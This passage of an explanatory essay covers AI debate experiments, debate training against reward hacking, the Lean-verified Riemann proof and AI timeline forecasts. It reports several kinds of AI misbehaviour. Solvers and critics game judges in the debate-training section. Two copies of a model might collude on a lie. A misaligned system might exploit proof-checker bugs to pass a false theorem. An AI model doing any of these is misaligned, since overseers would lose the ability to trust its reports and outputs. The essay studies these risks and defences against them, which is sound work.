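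In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues asked why debate helps some judges and not others. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, then acted as its own critic, free to agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. For comparison, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

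| Strong model | Judge | Problems each solved alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

The critic helped only if it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge treated its objections as claims to check. A big difference in problem-solving ability was not enough. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked solutions much less often once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a human judge could easily make the same mistake and choose whichever side sounded more knowledgeable.

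A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is surprising because, in theory, additional rounds let the judge settle harder problems. But these exchanges weren't designed to narrow a dispute to one checkable point, so they didn't really test that idea.

### Two studies of human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements from people about ten scientific and technical subjects that most of them didn't know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterwards. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an assigned statement, which might be the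 false one, and answered the judge's questions.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

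The researchers made sure that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general subject, which is why their initial accuracy was only 41%. Debate raised it to 57.6%, but guessing would have given 50%. Some of the improvement may have come from the low starting point, since people who merely reconsidered and guessed would also have moved towards 50%, though a final score above 50% suggests that they did more than that.

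People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In a larger sample that included the groups, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve the results, and a vote without discussion gave the best results.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could influence the judge even when an opponent could object. They had 369 people read AI debates about four detective stories and choose the guilty suspect. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to something it had said early on. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.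 Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, which is consistent with the persuasion experiments. However, the study was too small to show reliably that any one trick worked.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, each of the four mysteries kept the same speaking order in every version, and the correct side went first in two of them. Judges may have done better on those two because they were easier.

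The study probably shows debate at its weakest. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one AI judge. They rewrote the speeches of the side using a trick but left its opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point the trick out. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and 48% of them believed that side, compared with 63% of the other participants. An opponent trained to expose such tricks might help many more people notice them.

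### Debate as a way to train AI

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate for the purpose Irving and colleagues had in mind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a judge. In the comparison without debate, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the same model also wrote a critique, and the judge then voted eight times. If the solver got six votes, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

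Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is probably more important. When a question has no answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

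At first the critic also learned to cheat, by writing longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they accept that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think training by debate will probably teach systems to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They also report that in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic misled the judge with spurious objections even though the solver became more accurate.

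### Whether the truth is easier to defend

A dishonest debater has to keep its story consistent with everything the judge might check, while an honest one can just report the facts. Irving and colleagues found this in informal games in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. A player who claimed that a cat's green eye was a blade of grass had to explain why there was no other green around it.

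But false claims are often quick to make and slow to refute, and the truth may sound less plausible. In the trust study, true arguments did much better than false ones only with people who were already confident. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of three AI judges, all copies of one model, and instructed some to begin with a false belief. Judges in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one 25.8% of the time, but from the wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. The instructions may explain part of this difference, since a model told to hold a false belief may just be following instructions when it keeps that belief.

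A small average advantage for the truth would not be enough to make training work. Suppose the true side wins 57.6% of judges' votes, as it did with Carro and colleagues' human judges. This average could come from winning 80% of the votes on 60% of the questions and 24% on the other 40%:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 24% = 57.6%

A system that learned to recognise the second group of questions would get more reward by lying about them. Adding judges would barely help. With the split above, a majority of 101 independent judges would be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, or right about 60% of the time overall. The majority would be right about 94% of the time if every question had the same 57.6% chance of a correct vote. For debate to be reliable, judges have to favour the correct answer on each kind of question, and the experiments so far have mostly measured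 averages.

A developer who uses thousands of debates for training can look for patterns in which arguments win, but a person watching one debate needs the right answer from that debate. An accuracy of 57.6% would be a poor basis for deciding on surgery. Watching a debate should still be better than listening to one adviser who might be lying, and it may at least show a patient which test result to ask a doctor about.

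### Two copies of one model

Developers often use the same model for both debaters because the method needs opponents of similar strength. If one debater is much weaker, it may be unable to refute the other's lies. But two copies have learned from the same data, so they may share false beliefs and overlook the same mistakes.

Suppose a system answers 5% of questions wrongly. If a critic overlooks a fifth of these errors, 1% of all answers would be wrong and unchallenged. If the critic is a copy of the system and overlooks four-fifths of them because it has the same misconceptions, the figure would be 4%. Goldman's novice faces the same problem when a second expert merely echoes the first. The copy might still be excellent at catching arithmetic slips, which would make its agreement seem more reassuring than it was.

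In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a model used as its own critic caught enough errors to help three of five judges, so copies of a model evidently don't share all their mistakes. This makes sense for programming, where a critic can run through an example and see that the result is wrong. The experiment's result is less encouraging for historical or medical claims that both copies learned from the same mistaken source.

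Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether using different models helps, though it concerns judges, not debaters. Panels of seven AI judges discussed each debate after reading it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel contained different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven were copies of one model, a fall that could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may have contributed to their improvement. Even models from different companies may share errors, since they learn from much of the same text.

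The two systems might also cooperate. Irving and colleagues make one side's gain the other's loss to prevent this. If both systems earned a reward for appearing honest, they could agree on a consistent lie. With opposed rewards, each should try to expose the other, if it wants to win. But a misaligned system might care more about a later goal that it shares with its copy, and both could deliberately overlook a dangerous flaw. In the *AI 2027* scenario, researchers catch Agent-4's copies in a lie only by keeping them apart. A debate can't fully separate the systems because each has to read what the other writes.

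The two systems would be less likely to cooperate if the opponent were an older model or one from another company, but that opponent might be too weak to refute a superintelligence. Similarly, an honest adviser in Deception Chess is useful only if it plays well enough to notice bad advice. Developers could test opponents by planting known errors and measuring how many they report, though this would work less well if the systems could tell planted errors from real ones.

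### Questions with nothing for the judge to check

A debate helps only if it reaches a point that the judge can settle. In Irving and colleagues' simplest example of failure, two systems argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails, but the judge never sees the coin. Disputes about a foreign leader's private intentions can fail in the same way, because the judge can't check what the leader intends, however good the arguments on both sides are.

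Forecasts are hard to debate because the fact that would settle them doesn't exist yet, and because chance plays a part in them. Suppose Alice predicts that a new business will win its first 20 contracts, each of which it has a 50% chance of winning. Bob can't call any single win implausible, yet the chance of winning all 20 is less than one in a million. He can object to the prediction as a whole because the arithmetic is simple. In a model of an economy with millions of interacting events, he may have no such simple calculation to use. Irving and colleagues had no general solution for simulations that involve chance.

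Some knowledge is also hard to divide into steps. An experienced doctor may suspect a rare disease because a patient resembles others she has seen, even if she can't say exactly how. A superintelligence might know much of what it knows in this way. It could offer its record on similar cases as evidence, but the judge would then be relying on a track record again, with the problems that involves.

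Personal decisions often depend on how much someone values different things. Two systems advising a woman on whether to move abroad for work could settle disputes about salaries, pension rules and the cost of flights home, but they couldn't find a fact that determines how much weight she should give to living near her parents. Irving and colleagues suggest having one debater summarise all the considerations and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work if the considerations can be added up, but are unsure about other cases.

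For questions like these, the most useful result may be a debater that successfully argues that nobody can know the answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this, as long as the debater has to justify its claim, because otherwise it could avoid every hard question. People would notice if an adviser always claimed that nobody can know, but they would have much more trouble noticing if it should have said so and instead gave a confident answer its opponent could not refute.

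## The Riemann hypothesis: checking a proof that no human understands

The judge in a debate settles one small point and never sees most of the argument, but in mathematics a computer can check every step if someone writes the argument in a language the computer can process. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one such language, Lean. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was about 17 million lines long. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, endorsed a statement that the proof was correct. No human had read all of it, and Alpöge did not fully understand it.

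### What the hypothesis claims

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a method of Gauss's gives an estimate of about 78,627, which is about 129 too high (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The hypothesis limits how large such errors can become.

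Riemann studied the primes through the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. The input s can be a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to inputs for which the sum has no finite total. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If that is true, then for any x above 2,657 the error in the estimated number of primes up to x is less than

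√x × ln x / (8π)

as Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976. For a million, the limit is about 550.

Before the proof, computers had found trillions of zeros, all with the predicted real part, but this couldn't rule out an exception among the zeros they hadn't checked.

### Who found what

Alpöge adapted the argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even if a zero that repeats m times counts as m zeros. If someone can build a polynomial with an m-fold zero at each of the equation's N solutions, then

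N × m ≤ d

For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold zero at every solution would prove that there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians use calculus to confirm that a zero repeats, but calculus does not work on whole numbers.

Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates a repeated zero. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. According to the passage reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude suggested √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. If X is a million, the chain has 1,000 lifts.

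HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the work began in earnest on 6 October and reached a more general result on 16 November. Alpöge says that he guided the project to the right approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, paraphrased from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

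The only source for this division of credit is Alpöge himself. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and went public in the week of his announcement, though he rejects a cynical reading of the timing. Goldman's novice would take these interests into account when judging how much Claude contributed. They are irrelevant to whether the proof is correct, because the checks are the same whoever wrote it.

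### How long the proof is

Reports of the proof's length differ because some reporters confuse the code with a written account that Alpöge never published. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 603 days to finish.

Alpöge's announcement also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, but The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave it as the proof's length in December. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000 pages. The text has not been published, so outsiders cannot confirm either number.

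Most of the code turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge himself called it "full of garbage obviously". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter versions, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, making it 99.6% shorter than the original.

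### What Lean's kernel does

Microsoft developed the language, called Lean, in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Mathematicians later adopted it. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's basic rules or from something the kernel has already accepted.

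A simple example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals twice some whole number. The author of a proof starts with a = 2m and b = 2n, and has to find a whole number k for which a + b = 2k, so the author supplies k = m + n. The kernel then confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), using a law of arithmetic already in the library. The check is the same whether the author calculated k, guessed it or got it from an AI.

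A formal proof is therefore an unusually clear example of advice that people can check. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks to find their argument. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, once Lean had converted the argument into a file for checking, the fastest checker took three minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

### Matching the theorem to the hypothesis

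The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A file could define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean that 1 + 1 = 2 and then prove that. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore checks the statement first and the proof last.

The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. It states that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. A reader has to understand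 details like this to be sure that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

Next, dozens of people compiled the code, turning it into a form that a checker can process. Every file compiled without errors, and everyone who reported a result got the same exported file. Members of the community then wrote the statement in a separate file, using none of Alpöge's code and leaving the proof blank. Two independent tools showed that this statement was identical to the theorem Alpöge had proved.

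A proof can also pass Lean's check by assuming what it is meant to prove. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, or basic assumptions, including one that implies the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also relies on. He compared more than 8,000 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, to rule out a doctored library.

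### Several checkers and an inert file

The kernel can have bugs. For years, people guarded against them by running several checkers written by different programmers, since a bug in one was unlikely to be in the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why this came to seem insufficient that year. AI systems had become very good at finding bugs, and a brief spike of them turned up in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug than to produce a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless asked, but exploiting a bug would be an obvious strategy for a misaligned superintelligence that wanted people to believe a false theorem.

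More checkers make the strategy harder. If three programs each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three would accept it would be 0.01³, or one in a million. An AI that searched for flaws could do better than chance, but it would still need a single false proof that every checker accepted. The Riemann proof passed Lean's kernel and several independent programs written in different languages.

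None of this would help if Lean's logic itself had a flaw, because every faithful checker would share it, just as Goldman's second expert may only repeat the first. Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did con-ron, another checker with the same kind of guarantee.

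Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they could not process one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 compiled files, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. No checker found an error in either case.

Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle tamper with the software that checks it. As a last precaution, the communities ran their checkers on an export instead, a 62-gigabyte list of definitions and proof steps with nothing in it to execute. Anyone who takes advice from an untrusted AI could do the same by having the system hand over a fixed record of its reasoning and checking that record with a program that never runs anything the system wrote.

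### What people still take on trust

After all these checks, believing the theorem still requires a few assumptions. Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers and the zeta function have to be right, but they are far shorter than the proof, and many other projects use them. Set theory has to be consistent, which almost every mathematician already assumes. Computers and compilers have to work, though errors there would matter only if they affected many machines in the same way.

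People also have to report their results honestly. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company whose AI found the proof also supplied an AI that helped to test it. This would be worrying if his were the only check, but he published the files, and anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat his fastest check.

Most people will never do this, and they rely on those who have. They are still better off than a patient who relies on a doctor's judgement, because a single skilled outsider who found a mistake could show it to everyone else.

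### The generalised hypothesis and the Clay prize

The zeta function belongs to a family called Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes divide among groups such as those that end in 1, 3, 7 and 9. The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about the zeros of all of them. In their statement, the communities certify only the classical hypothesis, but Sutherland also checked a theorem about all Dirichlet L-functions. Techno-Science reports that the two shorter versions prove the same results and have passed several independent checks.

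Still wider versions of the hypothesis are less settled. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to a further class of zeta functions. The code for the extension compiles, but it takes three results from elsewhere as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems exactly. Until then, the checks show only that the extension follows from the three axioms.

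By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution to the classical problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a paper published in January 2027 could not qualify before January 2029. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, says that the principles behind the rules still hold, and that they concern both correctness and the acceptance "that flows from understanding". The computer checks have met only the requirement of correctness.

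### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), the company supplied Lean proofs for many of them and warned that the others could contain errors. If one mathematician spent a week on each manuscript, checking them all would take almost 14 years.

Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and found them internally consistent, though he did not claim to understand any of them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) shows that one person with the right software can do this for hundreds of results. But the Lean communities established more than internal consistency for the Riemann hypothesis. Someone also has to compare each formal theorem with the claim in the manuscript.

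That comparison is harder for new results. The Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement that experts had examined before anyone proved it. A new theorem may depend on ideas that no library contains, so the AI that writes the proof may also write the definitions. A subtle mistake in a definition could make an impressive theorem trivial, and the kernel would still accept the proof. The problem would grow with the system's ability, since a superintelligence would probably introduce more new concepts, and people would have to understand at least those to know what it had proved.

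### Knowing that and knowing why

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in an interview in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that someone who works through an ordinary paper line by line should finish with a deep understanding of why the result holds. He expected that a proof that passed the computer check would satisfy him too, but he had not yet done the work of understanding it.

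Before AI could write such proofs, people used Lean mainly to confirm arguments humans had devised. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that in 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked Lean's users to check a proof he was unsure of, because too few people knew the subject well enough. They confirmed it after half a year. In November 2026, by contrast, mathematicians were certain that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct but did not understand the idea behind it.

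Knowing that the hypothesis is true is very useful, even if nobody understands the proof. Large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, assume that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption for the versions that the proof covers. But they also hoped that a proof would connect different branches of mathematics, and they can't use this one to do that unless they understand it. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Chilean mathematician Hector Pasten compared a proof that people understood to a Rosetta Stone.

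The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but still found it slightly unsatisfying. Eugenia Cheng went further, arguing that the AI's proof is not mathematics, just as flying a helicopter to the top of Everest is not mountaineering. Her comparison works less well for someone who needs the result, such as a programmer whose algorithm depends on the generalised hypothesis, than for people who value working through the mathematics.

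Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, had argued before the announcement that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. Two days after the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had used three companies' AI systems to draft a 265-page explanation of the ideas, though several steps still lacked a readable proof. His draft divides the main argument into 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.

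By 2 December, Holtz (2026) had also written a short derivation for human readers, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. Other writers have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the work, and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

These explanations are less certain than the theorem. The kernel has checked the proof, but nobody has checked every sentence in a thousand pages of machine-written prose, and a reader could come away with a clear but mistaken idea of why the hypothesis is true. Readers can guard against this by applying what they have learned, much as Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters on new positions. A mathematician who understands the method should be able to simplify it or prove something new with it, and Lean can check the result.

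### A limit on accuracy and trust

People could accept the Riemann proof without assuming that Claude was reliable. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) examines what happens when people do make that assumption, and proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, under strict definitions of those terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate and use this assumption in their own reasoning. It is human-level if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve.

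The proof resembles Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an AI system, A, answers such questions. Someone writes a program, G, that queries A about whether G itself will ever stop. G stops only if A answers that it never will.

| A's answer about G | What G does | Is A's claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| "G stops" | Runs forever | No |
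| "G never stops" | Stops | No |
| "I don't know", or no answer | Runs forever | A has made no claim |

If A is accurate, it can't give either definite answer, so G runs forever. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G never stops. The person has solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not human-level.

Trust is essential to the person's argument, because someone who merely watched G run could never be sure that A was not about to answer. Greater intelligence wouldn't help A, because its correct answer would become false as soon as A gave it. The oracle in Heitzig's startup example has a similar difficulty, since its answer also changes the facts it is about.

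The theorem shows only that there is at least one question A can't answer correctly, and that question, G, is very artificial. A second AI system could answer it correctly, because G responds only to what A says. The same trick works on people. If a program asks Alice whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what she predicts, Alice can't predict it correctly, however clever she is, but Bob can.

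The theorem does not apply under weaker definitions. For example, if people trust a system because they think it is right 99.99% of the time, they can't conclude with certainty that G runs forever. The paper accepts that people who use real systems may rely on practical ideas of trust instead of its strict ones. Calibrated trust is also weaker than the theorem requires. The theorem therefore rules out a system that answers everything people can answer, never errs, and has users who treat its accuracy as a mathematical certainty, but it does not show that a reliable superintelligence would be less useful than a human adviser.

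The checkers have a related limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So con-leche's guarantee depends on set theory, and a proof of set theory's soundness would have to depend on something stronger still.

### Software, bridges, medicine and foreign policy

A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters did not expect one until 2035. Eliezer Yudkowsky reacted to the proof by predicting that the same methods would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He meant this as a warning, because people can test AI research too. His prediction also suggests that AI advice will improve fastest where people can check it, since developers can train a system on a checker's verdicts instead of users' approval. A proof could cover more of some other kinds of advice than others.

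| Advice | What a proof can settle | What people have to test | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether a program meets its specification | Whether the hardware behaves as assumed | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Engineering design | Whether the design holds up in a mathematical model | Materials, ground conditions and the model itself | How much risk is worth the saving in cost |
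| Medical treatment | Little beyond calculations such as doses | Average benefits and harms | Whether the treatment suits this patient |
| Foreign policy | Almost nothing | Some technical details | Other governments' intentions, and which risks to take |

Software comes closest to mathematics. A programmer can state in Lean what a program should do and ask an AI for both the program and a proof that it meets that specification. The weak point is the specification. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain every name from the input, no more and no fewer. Sorting needs only these two conditions, but nobody could specify a hospital's record system so neatly.

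A computer can verify that a bridge will carry a given load if its steel has a given strength. But the proof applies to a model of the bridge, and the model may leave out something that matters. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because a moderate wind made the deck twist in a way its designers had not considered. Proof checkers would have accepted a formal proof based on their calculations. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel, but a superintelligence's more unusual designs might fail in ways nobody thought to test.

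Nobody can prove mathematically that a new drug works, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of the human body. But people can test the drug in a randomised trial without trusting the AI that recommended it or understanding why it works. Trials are slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each of two groups. If an AI system could propose a thousand plausible drugs in an afternoon, testing them would take far more effort than proposing them, and most would have to wait. Trials also measure average effects, so someone would still have to judge whether a drug suits a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.

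A government that asks an AI whether to sign an arms treaty can't run the decision several hundred times, or see what would have happened if it had refused. Its rival may also change course when it learns of the decision. Debate is the main proposal for questions like this that have no proof, but it works only where the judge can settle the point in dispute. The government could at least test parts of the advice, such as whether its sensors would detect a hidden missile launch. It would still have to decide what the rival was likely to do and how much risk of being wrong to accept.

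## When superintelligence might arrive: the AI Futures forecast and its rivals

Published forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. One of the earliest comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, predicted that AI systems would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. The biggest single influence on the forecast was a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, released five days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

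### Superhuman researchers and expert-dominating AI

A company reaches the first milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. For example, if those humans would make 10 important discoveries a year, the AI systems alone would make 11, and the two together would make 15, then the company has reached SAR, although it would still do better to keep its human researchers.

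Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. It is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, but his definition requires a system to greatly exceed humans, so one that narrowly beat every expert would not qualify. SAR is further from superintelligence, because a system could be superhuman at AI research and still give poor advice about a divorce. But automated researchers could build better AI systems, which could then build even better ones (recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz expects this to lead quickly from SAR to TED-AI or beyond.

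All the AI Futures authors think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median arrival date for SAR has moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Suppose the chance of SAR in 2027 is 60% on that assumption, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, so they hope their forecast turns out to be wrong.

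### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them as saying they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

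The published evidence relies mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Scores on Anthropic's version of this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

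METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. But Anthropic could also have hired better researchers or had a run of good ideas, and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. However, the 80% figure may be too low if automating more research tasks is speeding up progress further.

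Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

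The public is therefore in the position of Goldman's novice and has to judge METR itself. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress, but the same news could lead governments to restrict the company.

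METR did criticise its host, which is some evidence of independence. It said Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

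### The arithmetic of acceleration

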